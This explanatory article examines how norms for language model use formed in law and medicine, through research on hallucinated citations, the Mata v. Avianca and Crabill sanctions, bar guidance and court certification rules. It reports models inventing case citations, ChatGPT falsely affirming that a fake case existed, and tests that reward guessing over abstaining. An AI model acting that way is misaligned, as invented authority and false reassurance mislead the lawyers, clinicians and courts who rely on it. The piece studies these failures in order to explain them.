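# How Quickly Professional Norms Form Around Language Model Use in Medicine and Law

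## What a professional norm is and how its delay can be measured

A professional norm is a standard of conduct that members of a profession expect of one another and enforce, formally or informally. Some norms are written in codes with penalties attached, while others are habits that colleagues enforce. For example, if a surgeon refuses to count swabs, the theatre nurses will object long before a regulator does. Since OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, lawyers, judges and clinicians have used language models in work for which a named professional is accountable, and both professions have had to settle what counts as careful use. The measured length of that delay depends a good deal on which start and end dates one picks.

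### Why a language model can invent a source

A language model is an AI system that learns from text and writes an answer to a request. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers first train a model on the patterns in a very large body of text (pretraining), then adjust it to give useful answers and fewer false ones (post-training). Neither stage gives the model a catalogue of sources to consult, although many products now add a search tool. Case citations follow a regular format (two party names, a volume number, an abbreviated law report, a page, a year), and a model can fill in that format fluently even when no such case exists. The result is usually called a hallucination, which is content that a model states as fact although it is false or has no source.

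In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) used a statistical argument to prove that pretraining leads to errors even when the training text contains none. Producing a true statement is at least as hard as sorting true statements from false ones, and under their assumptions a model's rate of false output is at least about twice its error rate on the sorting task. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern from which a model could work them out. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a freshly pretrained model should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates.

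This account applies less clearly to references. Kalai and Vempala (2023), in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, pointed out that the argument does not imply that models must make errors on facts that tend to appear more than once in the training text, such as references to articles and books. The argument probably still applies to an obscure district court ruling, which may appear once or never, unlike a landmark Supreme Court case, which appears many times.

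The way developers test their models explains the rest. Most tests award a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess can raise the score but never lower it. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined graded this way. They compared the models to students who bluff in an exam. They propose stating a confidence threshold in the question and setting the penalty for errors to match. At a threshold of 90%, a wrong answer loses nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right.

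Newer models still invent citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, ran the same 92 legal drafting prompts through eight successive ChatGPT models and checked more than 8,000 case citations against legal databases. The share of hallucinated citations was around 25% for the GPT-3.5 models, 1.23% for the best GPT-4o release of mid-2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1, from late 2025. In medicine, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, removed one reference from each of 69 published passages and asked the models to supply it without web search. In 55.4% of responses, the title matched no paper in four indexes. For the five models released in 2026, the share was 35.3%. Models with a search tool may well do better, but many people use models without one.

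Those counts cover fabricated citations, meaning references to decisions or papers that do not exist (Liu and colleagues also counted a real citation attached to the wrong case name). Misrepresented authority is harder to catch, because the decision or paper is real but does not say what the writer cites it for. Demir (2026) tested for something close to it in *Commit or Abstain?*. He took multiple-choice questions that ask what a cited case decided, replaced the right answer in 1,670 of them with a similar one from another case, and added the option "none of these". Six text-generating models still picked one of the wrong answers in 38% to 86% of those questions. The difference matters for any norm about checking, because anyone with a database can find out in a minute whether a case exists but has to read it to know whether it supports the argument.

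### Licence, duty and discipline

Medicine and law regulate themselves more than most occupations do. Nobody may practise either without a licence, and the profession has a large say in who gets and keeps one. In the United States, physicians hold most of the seats on a typical state medical board, and state supreme courts oversee admission to the bar. British regulators such as the General Medical Council and the Solicitors Regulation Authority work under statute and have lay members, which limits how far the professions regulate themselves.

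A doctor owes care to the patient, and a lawyer owes competence and loyalty to the client and candour to the court. These duties come with the licence and are personal, so neither professional can hand them to an assistant or to software. Regulators can warn, fine, suspend or strike off a practitioner who breaches them, and a judge can penalise a lawyer directly for what that lawyer files. Doctors also face negligence claims, in which a court compares their conduct with the standard of care, the conduct expected of a reasonably competent clinician. Courts base that standard largely on what other clinicians do, so a habit that spreads widely enough among doctors can acquire legal force without a written rule.

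Both professions already had duties of honesty and competence in 2022. A lawyer who cited a non-existent case in 2015 was already breaking the rules. American lawyers also had a duty to keep up with technology. More than 71% of respondents to the 2023 technology survey by the American Bar Association (ABA), the national lawyers' organisation, acknowledged this duty, but about a quarter said they did not know enough about AI to name its main benefit. The two professions had yet to form narrower shared expectations about how thoroughly to check a model's output, who should check it, and whom to tell that a model was involved.

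### Five steps of norm formation

Five steps, each of which leaves some trace in the record, mark the formation of such an expectation.

1. The first public failure: an error that people outside the office or clinic learn about and trace to a language model.
2. The first sanction: a court or regulator imposes a penalty, from a warning or fine to suspension.
3. Guidance: a professional body publishes a statement of what its members should do, with no penalty of its own.
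4. A binding rule: a court, licensing body or legislature adopts a requirement whose breach it can punish.
5. Changed behaviour: practitioners in general do the work differently.

The order can vary. In *Mata v. Avianca*, the 2023 New York case that made fabricated citations notorious, the judge imposed a sanction under existing rules on court filings, without needing a rule about AI. A profession can also issue guidance before anything has gone publicly wrong.

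Changed behaviour is by far the hardest step to put a date on, because it does not happen on a single day and written policies are a poor guide to it. LawSites' *AI adoption among legal professionals has more than doubled in a year* (2026) reported a survey of more than 1,300 legal professionals by the software company 8am, in which 9% said their firm had a written AI policy that it actively enforced and 43% said it had no policy and no plan for one. The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) cites a separate survey by the software company Clio in which 57% of solo practitioners had no AI policy. But lawyers may check every citation or none, whether or not they have a policy.

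Writers on technology law describe a "pacing problem", in which technologies change faster than legislatures and agencies can respond, so the gap between practice and rules widens. Gary Marchant and colleagues popularised the phrase in a 2011 book. It describes statutes better than professions, because a court can apply a general duty of candour to a new tool the week the tool causes trouble.

The political scientists Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink offered a fuller account in 1998, for norms among states. In the first stage, advocates they called norm entrepreneurs persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a norm. After a tipping point, which they thought rarely came before about a third of states had adopted the norm, it cascades as others follow for legitimacy and esteem. In the last stage, people internalise the norm and stop debating it. In a profession, guidance belongs mostly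 to the first stage, the spread of rules to the second, and fully changed behaviour to the third. The analogy is limited because a professional regulator, unlike any world body, can compel conformity by threatening to take away a licence. That ought to speed up the cascade, though compelled conformity may be slow to turn into habit.

### How fast use grew

A norm about a tool has little to govern until people use the tool, so adoption records give one possible starting date for measuring the delay. *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* (2026), a press release from the American Medical Association, the largest association of physicians in the United States, reports that 81% of doctors use AI in their practices, up from 38% in 2023. In the association's full report, the *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), 72% of physicians said they currently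 incorporated at least one of 17 listed AI uses into their practice. The 81% also includes the 9% who were uncertain which uses their practice offered, and the association labels the combined group "any awareness or use".

The figure for 2024 has the same flaw. *2 in 3 physicians are using health AI* (Henry, 2025), an article from the association's news service, gave 66%, which combines the 48% who named a use with the 18% who were uncertain. The 2023 questionnaire had no "uncertain" option. Without the uncertain answers, the comparable figures are 38%, 48% and 72%, as printed in TechTarget's *Data privacy, AI safety assurances key to physician adoption of AI* (2026), so use slightly less than doubled. Even this comparison is inexact, because the association lengthened its list of uses from 15 to 17 and counted some partly completed questionnaires for the first time in 2026.

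The 72% figure is also not a measure of language model use, because the list includes assistive diagnosis, translation and the prediction of health risks, which other kinds of software can perform. Summarising medical research and standards of care is a better proxy. The share of physicians reporting this use rose from 6% in 2023 to 13% in 2024 and 39% in early 2026. If most of those summaries come from language models, which seems likely, then roughly 39% to 72% of American physicians were using a language model at work by early 2026.

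No single survey series tracks lawyers' AI use from 2023 to 2026. In the ABA's surveys, use rose from 10.9% of 440 lawyers in 2023 to 30% of 512 in 2024, but the 2024 report never defined artificial intelligence, as LawSites' *ABA tech survey finds growing adoption of AI in legal practice* (2025) noted. Use also varied with firm size, from 18% of lawyers practising alone to 46% at firms of 100 or more lawyers, according to ABA Journal's *AI adoption is growing, but some are hesitant*. The State Bar of Texas' *Texas attorneys AI use more than doubled since 2024* (2026) reported an increase from 30% in 2024 to 62% in 2026.

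Most of the other surveys come from companies that sell products to lawyers, and people interested in AI may be more likely to answer them. The British figures are from the legal publisher LexisNexis, in *Lawyers cross into the new era of generative AI*, *Fast law* and *Scaling up* (2026), with the 2025 value from Legal Futures' *Growing number of lawyers worried about AI errors*. The news service Law360 published its results in *What Attorneys Really Think Of AI* (2025) and *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *83% of Lawyers Use AI But Efficiency Gains Lag* (2026) drew on responses from more than 700 lawyers. Sources disagree about the years of the first two 8am survey results, 27% and 31%. LawSites dated them to 2024 and 2025, but a sponsored page, ABA Journal's *Legal Industry Report 2025* (2025), dated them to 2023 and 2024. The earlier dates are more plausible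 because the next survey, which found 69%, was already under way in September and October 2025.

| Survey and what it counts | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American Medical Association: US physicians naming at least one AI use | 38% | 48% | – | 72% |
| Same survey: AI summaries of research and standards of care | 6% | 13% | – | 39% |
| American Bar Association: US lawyers in private practice, "AI" undefined | 11% | 30% | – | – |
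| State Bar of Texas: Texas lawyers using AI | – | 30% | – | 62% |
| 8am: legal professionals, mostly US, using generative AI at work | 27% | 31% | 69% | – |
| Law360: US lawyers using generative AI | – | 35% | 54% | 70% (law firms only, weekly use of AI) |
| LexisNexis: UK legal professionals | 11% (July) | 26% (January), 41% (September) | 61% | 94% |
| Bloomberg Law: lawyers using AI at work | – | – | – | 83% |

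Estimates of use within a single year differ widely, but they all show use rising. In both professions, use grew from a minority to a majority of practitioners within about three years of ChatGPT's release, and most of the rise came after 2024.

### Measuring norm lag

Norm lag is the time between a stated starting point and a stated step in norm formation:

norm lag = date of the step − starting date

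Suppose that a court's binding rule on AI use takes effect on 1 January 2026. Its lag is 37 months if counted from the release of ChatGPT, and about 31 months if counted from May 2023, when the fabricated citations in *Mata* became news. If the count starts when half of lawyers used the technology, the lag depends on the survey. More than half of Law360's respondents used it by March 2025, which gives a lag of at least ten months. On 8am's figures, use could have reached half as late as October 2025, which would make the lag less than three months. In Texas, it may not have reached half until 2026, in which case the lag would be negative because the rule took effect first. A lower threshold gives an earlier start. In both the British and ABA surveys, use reached 10% in 2023 or earlier, close to the first public failure.

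The release date is the best starting point for comparing the two professions because it is indisputable and the same for both, but it counts months when hardly any of a profession's members had used the tool. Starting from an adoption threshold corrects for that but adds the noise of the surveys. Counting from the first public failure isolates the response to a known problem, but it makes a profession whose failures stay hidden look quicker to respond. Court filings are mostly public, and opposing lawyers have every reason to look up the citations, whereas clinical notes are confidential, and an error in one may never come to light or may pass for an ordinary slip. Medicine's first public failure is therefore likely to look late, which would make its response look quick.

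The date of the step must be chosen with the same care. The first court to adopt a rule may act years before the typical court, so a lag measured to the first adoption shows how fast the quickest member of a profession moved. If a step has not yet happened, its lag is at least the time elapsed so far. In early December 2026, that minimum was 48 months, counted from the release of ChatGPT.

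## The first sanctions and the first bar guidance, 2023 to 2024

### The brief in *Mata v. Avianca*

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca in February 2022, saying that a metal serving cart had struck his knee on a flight from El Salvador to New York. Avianca moved the case to the federal district court in Manhattan, where Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, was not admitted to practise. Peter LoDuca, a colleague of more than 25 years, became the lawyer of record, while Schwartz kept doing the work. In January 2023 Avianca asked the court to dismiss the claim because Mata had missed the two-year limit set by the Montreal Convention, a treaty on international air travel. Schwartz wanted legal authority for the argument that a bankruptcy had paused that limit.

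Judge P. Kevin Castel's *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023) describes what happened next. The firm's research subscription gave limited access to federal cases, so Schwartz tried ChatGPT, which he had heard about from relatives and the press and took for a kind of search engine. He first told it to argue that bankruptcy suspends the deadline, and it replied in general terms without citing any cases. He then asked for case law, specific holdings and more cases, and ChatGPT made them up. Schwartz had only excerpts of these cases when he wrote the brief. LoDuca signed it under penalty of perjury on 1 March 2023, after reading it for flow and grammar but without looking up any of the cases.

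Two weeks later Avianca's lawyers told the court that they could not find most of the decisions, and they listed seven. LoDuca forwarded their reply to Schwartz without reading it. Schwartz did read it, but neither of them withdrew the brief. Castel searched for the cases himself and could not find them either, and in April he ordered LoDuca to produce copies of nine decisions. LoDuca asked for more time, falsely claiming to be on holiday when it was Schwartz who was away. He then signed an affidavit that Schwartz had drafted, attaching purported copies or excerpts of eight of the nine.

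Six of those eight were invented. *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, supposedly a federal appeals decision, begins as a suit over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight from Bangkok. A second fake cites itself as precedent. The brief, the most famous example of fabricated citations, also misrepresented genuine cases. Castel found that only one of them, and part of another, supported the point for which Schwartz had cited it.

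On 4 May Castel issued an order to show cause, which requires a person to explain why the court should not penalise them. Schwartz admitted using ChatGPT on 25 May, twelve weeks after the filing. He said he had used it to "supplement" his research, but conceded at the hearing on 8 June that it had been his research. He also produced screenshots in which he asked ChatGPT whether *Varghese* was a real case and it answered that it was. In May he offered these as evidence that the chatbot had misled him, but in June he said the exchange had confirmed his suspicions. On 22 June Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty jointly on the two lawyers and their firm. He also ordered them to send his ruling to Mata and to every judge named as an author of the fake decisions.

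### Rule 11 and conscious avoidance

Under Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, anyone who presents a paper to a federal court certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that existing law supports its legal arguments or that there is a serious case for changing the law. Since 1993 the certification has also covered later advocacy, so a lawyer violates the rule by continuing to advocate an argument after learning that it has no merit. Richmond (2025) observed in *The Deceptively Simple Rule 11 Signature Requirement* that lawyers often sign court papers without considering what the signature means, and LoDuca is an extreme example.

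Castel did not need a rule about AI, because an invented decision is not existing law and gives no ground for changing the law, whether a lawyer, a trainee or a chatbot invented it. He added that there is nothing inherently improper about using a reliable AI tool.

Castel did need to find bad faith, because he was acting on his own initiative. The 1993 amendments made deterrence the sole purpose of Rule 11 sanctions and created a "safe harbour" for lawyers who withdraw a bad filing, as the Federal Judicial Center, the research agency of the federal courts, has described. The Second Circuit (2003), the federal appeals court whose territory includes New York, explained that an opponent who wants sanctions must first serve the request on the lawyer and wait 21 days, and may take it to the judge only if the lawyer has not withdrawn or corrected the paper. A lawyer gets no such chance when a judge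 acts on his own initiative, so the Second Circuit requires the judge to find that the lawyer acted in bad faith. When an opponent requests sanctions, it is enough that the lawyer acted unreasonably.

Carelessness was therefore not enough. Castel wrote that poor and sloppy research alone would merely have been unreasonable. He relied on conscious avoidance, a criminal law doctrine that treats a person as knowing something if they are aware of a high probability that it is true and deliberately avoid confirming it. Schwartz had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. He had read Avianca's reply, and he understood from the April orders that the judge could not find the cases either. He still prepared an affidavit presenting them as genuine. LoDuca avoided the facts by not reading Avianca's reply, even after the court had ordered him to produce the cases. Castel also based his finding on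 the false statements about the holiday and the "supplement".

Castel also held that LoDuca had already acted in bad faith on 1 March, before anybody challenged the brief, by signing it without any inquiry. On that reasoning, a lawyer who checks nothing can be sanctioned even if he is truthful afterwards. But Castel wrote that the record would look "quite different" if the lawyers had told the truth in March or April, so he probably would not have imposed the same penalty for the brief alone.

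The sum was small because Rule 11 limits a sanction to what is enough to deter repetition. The publicity had already provided much of that deterrence, the firm had arranged training, neither lawyer had a disciplinary record, and Avianca had not asked for its costs. Other courts later imposed far heavier penalties.

### A fake decision enters the databases

Castel attached the text of *Varghese* to his ruling as an appendix, with a watermark prohibiting citation. In UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), a librarian who watched it happen recounts that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, loaded the full text along with the ruling and turned the citations inside it into links, as they would for a real decision. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image of the fake decision and added a disclaimer.

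The slip was more serious than it looks, because looking up a case in a database is the check that would have exposed Schwartz's fake cases. That check is much less useful if the database may return a fake case with working links.

Westlaw places an editor's note above any decision that discusses suspect citations, saying that AI tools probably generated the citations and that links are unavailable. In June 2026 Lexis was replacing its 2023 wording with a boxed notice and a pink warning triangle. It also planned to explain what was wrong with each citation, such as whether the whole case was fictional or only a quotation from it. On 5 June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried warnings.

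The containment has mostly worked, although both databases have occasionally linked a fake case to the real one that shares its citation. By June 2026, other courts had cited *Mata* at least 265 times. Only one had cited *Varghese*, in a decision disciplining another lawyer for the same thing. The warnings don't help with new filings, because the companies add them only after a court has caught a fake case and written about it.

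### *People v. Crabill*

On the evening of 4 May 2023, the day of Castel's order to show cause, a Colorado lawyer named Zachariah Crabill filed a motion containing cases he had found through ChatGPT. His client owed $31,350 after failing to answer an opponent's motion. Crabill had been in practice for 18 months and had never drafted a motion to set aside a judgment, and he spent about six and a half hours adapting his firm's templates. He used ChatGPT to find more legal authority for the draft. When he had tried it in April, he had checked its answers with online research tools and come away confident, but this time, with the deadline close, he checked nothing. The details of his case come from the Colorado Supreme Court's *Stipulation to Discipline Pursuant to C.R.C.P. 242.19* (2023), the agreement that settled his disciplinary case.

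The next morning, about an hour before the hearing, Crabill texted his paralegal that he thought all his ChatGPT citations were "garbage". He did not withdraw the motion, and when the judge questioned the citations, he blamed a legal intern. Six days later he filed an affidavit explaining that he had used ChatGPT.

On 22 November 2023, Colorado's Presiding Disciplinary Judge suspended the lawyer Zachariah Crabill for a year and a day (*People v. Zachariah C. Crabill*, 2023). Crabill had to serve 90 days of the suspension, and would not have to serve the rest if he completed two years of probation. Colorado's chief lawyer regulator knew of no earlier discipline in the state involving AI, according to the Denver Gazette's *Disciplinary judge approves lawyer's suspension for using ChatGPT to generate fake cases*.

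In the agreement, the regulator and Crabill classed his reliance on ChatGPT as negligent. Under the ABA's standards for lawyer discipline, isolated negligence that does little or no harm generally calls for an admonition, the mildest formal sanction. They classed his failure to withdraw the motion and his story about the intern as knowing, for which the standards prescribe suspension. So nearly all of the penalty appears to have been for what he did after discovering the error. The law professor Eugene Volokh read the case the same way in The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer Who Filed ChatGPT-Written Motion with Hallucinated Cases*.

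*Crabill* is a weak precedent because the two sides negotiated the outcome instead of testing the reasoning at a contested hearing, and they agreed that it would have no effect in other lawyers' cases. Neither *Mata* nor *Crabill* settled what should happen to a lawyer who carelessly files invented cases and admits the mistake at once.

### The first state guidance

On 16 November 2023, six days before Crabill's suspension, the State Bar of California approved its *Practical Guidance* on generative AI, according to its *Ethics & Technology Resources*. Daily Journal's *Generative AI in legal practice* describes the State Bar as the first lawyer regulator to issue such guidance. The State Bar's working group had watched product demonstrations and surveyed every licensed lawyer in the state. The guidance was not binding and did not change any professional rules.

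Florida followed on 19 January 2024. The bar's governors approved its opinion unanimously after a November draft drew about a dozen comments, according to LawNext's *Florida Bar Ethics Opinion OKs Lawyers' Use of Generative AI* (2024). The Florida Bar's *Opinion 24-1* (2024), also advisory, centers on an analogy between AI and nonlawyer assistants. Florida's rule on supervising those assistants covers only people, but the bar applied the same standards to AI. A lawyer must review a model's work as they would a paralegal's and verify that all its research is accurate and sufficient. Lawyers also may not give a model any task that needs their personal judgment, such as negotiating a claim.

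In Florida, the guidance came before generative AI was in wide use among lawyers. In the bar's 2024 membership survey, 80% said they did not use it in their practices, according to Florida Bar News' *Florida Lawyers on AI*.

### Formal Opinion 512

The ABA's ethics committee issued Formal Opinion 512, on lawyers' use of generative AI, on 29 July 2024. *ABA Ethics Opinion on Generative AI Offers Useful Framework*, in Business Law Today, noted that bar regulators in New Jersey, New York and Pennsylvania had already published guidance. The opinion binds nobody directly, because it interprets the ABA's Model Rules, on which the states base their own binding rules. Muchman (2024), a member of the committee, presented it in *Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* as guidance on lawyers' ethical obligations when they use these tools.

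The duty of competence requires a lawyer to have a reasonable understanding of what the particular tool can and cannot do, and to keep that understanding current, but the committee did not ask lawyers to become experts. How much they must verify depends on the tool and the task. For example, a lawyer who wants summaries of a large batch of contracts need not read every contract if they have already checked the tool's summaries of a smaller set by hand and found them accurate. Less checking may also be enough when the tool is built for legal work or when the lawyer only wants ideas.

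That test suits contract summaries better than citations. Crabill had also tested ChatGPT, and he wrongly trusted it because the results were good. Even at GPT-5.1's error rate of 6.57%, a lawyer who checks ten citations has about an even chance (0.9343 to the tenth power, or 51%) of finding nothing wrong, if the errors occur independently. Although a short trial can reveal a bad tool, it cannot show that a tool's output is safe to use unchecked when a single invented case may bring a sanction.

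For court filings, the committee avoided this problem by relying on the duty of candour. Before submitting anything to a court, lawyers must review the model's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any misstatements of law or fact, misleading arguments and failures to mention controlling authority. A lawyer therefore cannot use the sliding scale to justify checking only some of the citations in a brief.

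The committee's main confidentiality concern was tools that learn from what users type, because one client's information could appear in an answer to someone else, even within the same firm. A lawyer needs the client's informed consent before entering information about the case into such a tool, and a boilerplate sentence in the engagement letter does not count as consent. Florida had only recommended getting consent when a third party's program would receive confidential information.

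The duty of communication is looser. Lawyers must tell clients that they use AI only if the client asks, the terms of the engagement require it, or the output will influence a significant decision, such as one that depends on a forecast of the case's outcome.

As part of their duty to supervise, the lawyers who run a firm have to set clear policies on permitted uses, train lawyers and staff, and take reasonable care with outside suppliers. If LoDuca's firm had done this, he might have asked Schwartz where the cases came from. Few respondents to the 2026 8am survey reported an enforced AI policy, which suggests that many firms have not followed this part of the opinion.

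The committee's advice on fees drew the most criticism. A lawyer who bills by the hour may charge for the time spent prompting the tool and checking its output, but not for the hours it saved. Lawyers usually may not bill a client for learning to use a tool they will use in other work. These points follow easily from older rules, but the committee also suggested that keeping the same flat fee may be unreasonable if AI makes the work much faster. LLRX's *Artificial Intelligence, ABA Formal Opinion 512 And Access To Justice* welcomed the opinion's acceptance of AI and its advice on confidentiality but argued that it "misfires" on fees. Josten (2025), in *Is ABA Formal Opinion 512 off the mark?*, called the limits on alternatives to hourly billing potentially troubling. His employer, Thomson Reuters, sells AI tools to law firms and so has an interest in how they may bill for AI-assisted work.

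The objection has some force, because a client who agrees to a flat fee is buying a finished piece of work, and a lawyer has little reason to invest in speed if faster work must mean a lower fee. Virginia has since taken a different position. Under the Virginia State Bar's *Legal Ethics Opinion 1901*, time is only one of several factors in a reasonable fee, and a lawyer need not lower the fee merely because AI shortened the job. The bar submitted the opinion to the state's supreme court in July 2025, and the court approved it.

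### Old duty or new norm

Lawyers disagree about whether any of this was new. The Second Circuit addressed the question in *Park v. Kim*, decided on 30 January 2024. Jae Lee, a lawyer appealing the dismissal of a malpractice suit, had cited a non-existent case from ChatGPT. Law360's *2nd Circ. Rebukes Atty For Fake Citation In Latest AI Blunder* reported that she told the court it would be prudent to advise the profession to use the new technology with caution. The judges instead referred her for possible discipline and held that no special rule is necessary to inform a licensed lawyer that her submissions must be accurate. According to NDNY-FCBA's *Second Circuit Indicates That Rule 11 Covers Relying on Generative AI*, that passage settled the matter under Rule 11. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Second Circuit Refers Lawyer for Disciplinary Proceedings Based on AI-Hallucinated Case*, Volokh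 counted it as the thirteenth case of AI-hallucinated citations he had seen in a year.

The best argument for the old-duty view is that a lawyer who reads every case before citing it cannot file a fake one, whatever tool suggested it, and lawyers were supposed to read their cases long before 2022. Reading the cases would have prevented the invented citations in *Mata*, *Crabill* and *Park*. California's ethics committee still took much the same position in May 2026, when Mohebbi and Brewer (2026) wrote in *Request for Approval and Publication of Updated 2026 Practical Guidance* that existing duties, with updated guidance and commentary, would be enough until AI raised problems they could not handle.

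On the other hand, what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on what is likely to go wrong. Before ChatGPT, a citation with a court, date and quotation nearly always led to a real decision. The usual risks were that a later court had overruled the decision or that it did not quite support the point. Schwartz testified that he "just never thought it could be made up", which is easy to believe of the day he filed the brief, though not of the weeks afterwards. Castel called the submission of fake cases unprecedented. Checking that a case exists has since become a separate step that lawyers need to be taught.

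The better evidence for the view that new norms are forming comes from fees and confidentiality. Nobody could have deduced from the old rules that a lawyer needs a client's consent before typing case details into one kind of chatbot but not another. The ABA's committee and Virginia's bar both started from the word "reasonable" and reached different conclusions about flat fees. California's supreme court seems to have thought that non-binding guidance was not reaching everyone. In August 2025 it directed the State Bar to consider adding the 2023 principles to the official comments on the professional rules, and to cover AI agents too. The State Bar's committee proposed new comments to six rules but did not change the text of the rules.

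The old-duty view is right about the law on fabricated citations. Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata* less than seven months after ChatGPT's release, before California, Florida or the ABA had published any guidance, because a binding rule already existed. His speed is therefore poor evidence that lawyers' habits were changing equally fast. On questions that needed new answers, such as consent and fees, the profession took about 12 to 20 months to produce non-binding advice. Meanwhile, some judges did not share the *Park* panel's confidence that lawyers didn't need to be told of their duty, and had begun to issue standing orders on AI for their own courtrooms.

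## Court rules on checking and disclosing AI use

### Judge Starr's order and its successors

At the end of May 2023, about three weeks before Castel penalised the lawyers in *Mata*, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in northern Texas, began requiring lawyers in his courtroom to file a certificate about generative AI. They had to state either that it would draft no part of their filings or that a human would check anything it drafted against printed law reports or a traditional legal database. Starr's reasons were that the models make things up, can be biased, and have sworn no oath to uphold the law.

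This was a standing order, an instruction that applies to every case before a particular judge. American federal judges can issue one without a committee or a consultation, so Starr could act within weeks of the first public failure. The drawback is that the next judge can write a different one. The Civil Justice Council's *Use of AI for Preparing Court Documents*, a 2026 interim report from the body that advises on civil procedure in England and Wales, quotes an order by José Arteaga, a magistrate judge in Pennsylvania, and the local rules of Starr's district. JD Supra's *The Eastern District of Texas Announces Planned Amendment to AI-Related Local Rule* describes the neighboring district's approach. Judge Nina Wang of the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado set her terms in the *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*.

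| Court or judge | Must the filer disclose AI use? | Must the filer check or certify accuracy? |
|---|---|---|
| Judge Starr, Northern District of Texas (May 2023) | Only by choosing between the two statements | Yes, for AI-drafted text |
| Northern District of Texas, local rules (September 2024) | Yes, on the first page of a brief; the judge may ask which parts | Not in this rule |
| Judge Arteaga, Eastern District of Pennsylvania (May 2025) | Yes, with the tool, how the filer used it and the exact portions | Yes, for every citation to the law or the record |
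| Eastern District of Texas, local rule (revised October 2025) | No | Yes, for AI output |
| Judge Wang, District of Colorado | Yes, and filers who used no AI must say so | Yes, for AI-drafted text and all legal citations |

The Eastern District of Texas at first applied its rule only to self-represented litigants. Its chief judge extended the rule to lawyers on 31 October 2025, after the court had seen more and more filings containing unverified AI output.

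Judge Wang requires a signature from everyone who contributed to the draft. In *Mata*, that requirement would have applied to Schwartz, who wrote the brief, as well as LoDuca, who only signed it. One litigant challenged what appears to be the same order on several constitutional grounds, including compelled speech and due process. He also argued that it intruded on work product, the confidential material a party prepares for a case, and that the court was legislating from the bench. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) reported that the court found no merit in any of these arguments.

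### What disclosure and certification each achieve

A disclosure rule requires the filer to tell the court that AI helped with a document, while a certification rule requires the filer to state that somebody has checked it. The two requirements are independent. A lawyer can truthfully disclose that ChatGPT wrote a brief full of invented cases, or certify that a brief is accurate without mentioning that a model drafted all of it.

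Disclosure gives the judge and the other side a reason to check a brief more closely. It also requires the person signing to find out how a colleague produced the draft, which LoDuca never asked. But the warning becomes less informative as AI use spreads. Suppose everyone complies and every invented case comes from a brief written with AI. If one brief in ten involves AI, a brief with a notice is ten times as likely as the average brief to contain an invented case. If seven in ten do, it is only about 1.4 times as likely. Given the adoption surveys, American courts are probably now closer to seven in ten than to one in ten. Compliance is also doubtful, since a filer too careless to look up the cases may well leave out the notice.

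Deciding what to disclose is also a problem. The Civil Justice Council's working group distinguished three uses of AI: writing out facts or evidence; spelling, transcription or formatting; and using research software to find cases or generate arguments. Its members disagreed about whether the research software should concern them. They expected lawyers would soon struggle to say when they had used AI, because suppliers are building it into ordinary legal software. They also feared that declarations would prompt more questions and delay, and that naming the tool might seem to shift responsibility from the lawyer to the software.

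Certification avoids most of these difficulties because it concerns the error itself, whether a program or a person caused it. The usual objection is that lawyers already have a duty to check that their authorities exist. Nicole Black, a lawyer who works for the legal software company 8am, argued in *Florida joins New York, adopting its own AI rule* (2026) that it "borders on absurd" to make them state this. She pointed out that briefs contained wrong citations long before AI, and that courts used to excuse them as slips because they assumed the lawyer had read the cases. She would rather educate lawyers and penalise the negligent ones than add rules.

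A certification can do more than repeat the duty, although Black is right that the duty is old. Depending on its wording, it can change what a judge must find before imposing a sanction, and it can apply to people who have no professional licence. A signature does not guarantee that the signer took care, as LoDuca's case shows.

### The Fifth Circuit's refusal and the Tenth Circuit's rule

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed to extend Starr's idea to every brief it received. Lawyers and self-represented litigants would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft the document or that a human had reviewed the generated text, citations and analysis for accuracy. Most of the lawyers who commented opposed the proposal, many because they thought the existing rules were enough. In June 2024 the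 court decided not to adopt a special rule for the time being. It reminded lawyers of their existing duties and warned that using AI would not excuse misconduct.

In November 2026, the Tenth Circuit, based in Denver, became the first federal appeals court to adopt such a rule. Lawyers and self-represented parties there must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations, as Henderson reported in *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule* (2026). From the start of 2027, if someone violates the rule, the court can treat the affected issue as waived, strike the document, affirm the lower court's decision, or dismiss the appeal. It can also fine the offender or make them pay some of the opponent's legal fees. Several of these penalties fall on the client, who may not have known how the lawyer did the research.

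The Tenth Circuit had already imposed the harshest of these sanctions without a rule. In *Moore v. City of Del City* (2025), it upheld the dismissal of a self-represented woman's employment claim and, as an alternative ground, dismissed her appeal as a sanction for misusing generative AI in her filings. That September, the circuit's panel for bankruptcy appeals issued a general order on AI, *In re: Use of Artificial Intelligence in Court Submissions* (2025), saying that chatbots lacked the accuracy legal writing needs. The new rule therefore mainly adds notice. A person with no lawyer is more likely to learn of the danger from a form than from a past judgment, though the Fifth Circuit's commenters would presumably call the notice redundant.

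### Florida replaces its local orders

Florida went from local orders to a single statewide rule in about four months. The state's main trial courts are divided into 20 districts called judicial circuits. In February 2026, the chief judges of two neighbouring circuits issued orders that agreed in principle but differed in wording.

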